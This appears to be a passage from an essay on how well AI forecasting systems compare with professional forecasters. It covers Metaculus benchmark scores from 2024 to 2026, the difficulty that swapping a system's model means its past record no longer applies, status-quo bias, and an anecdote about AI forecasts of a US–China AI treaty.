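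Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 round, in which ten professionals answered 99 questions and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the AI systems. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best AI systems, which it had chosen by their results on other questions. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

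| Round | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the AI team typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The professionals were still ahead in both 2026 rounds, but by too little to rule out luck. Individually, they did better than the team scores suggest, and four of the ten beat every AI system in the summer. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led every round "by a large margin", which was fair for most earlier rounds but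 not for the 2026 ones.

Opinions about AI forecasters have gone out of date just as fast. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasting systems, but the Metaculus scores support both of his judgements.

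A new AI model has no record of its own. When a company puts a newer model into its forecasting system, the old scores come from a partly different forecaster, even if the system keeps its name. Metaculus lets developers do this during a round. Testing the new model on old questions is risky because it may have learned the answers in training, and waiting for new results takes time. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to its main ranking, and by the time a model has a long record, its developer has usually replaced it.

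Anyone who trusts the new model is therefore assuming that its predecessor's skill carried over. Using the superforecasters' 2024 scores to judge AI systems in 2026 involves a similar assumption about the superforecasters. Both assumptions may be reasonable for ordinary questions, since newer models have generally been better and superforecasters' accuracy tends to last. But anyone who uses either score to judge forecasts of an AI catastrophe must also assume that skill carries over to a new subject, a longer horizon and a different kind of outcome.

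AI forecasters may also favour the status quo too much, as Sempere suspects human forecasters do. Metaculus told its own AI systems that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A system that follows this advice can score well on short-term questions without showing whether it would recognise a case of rapid change.

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* notes that nobody has compared humans and AI systems on the hardest subjects, which it says include emerging technology and strategic risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is more impressed by the AI systems and thinks they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But he says researchers still need to find out how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of question.

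In July, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. People who share his concerns about AI were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside the range in which AI forecasters are reliable. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust these forecasters.

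He may have been right about the treaty, but he decided the question was out of range only after seeing an answer he didn't like. A reader can avoid this by deciding, before she asks for a forecast, which kinds of question she trusts a human or AI forecaster on.
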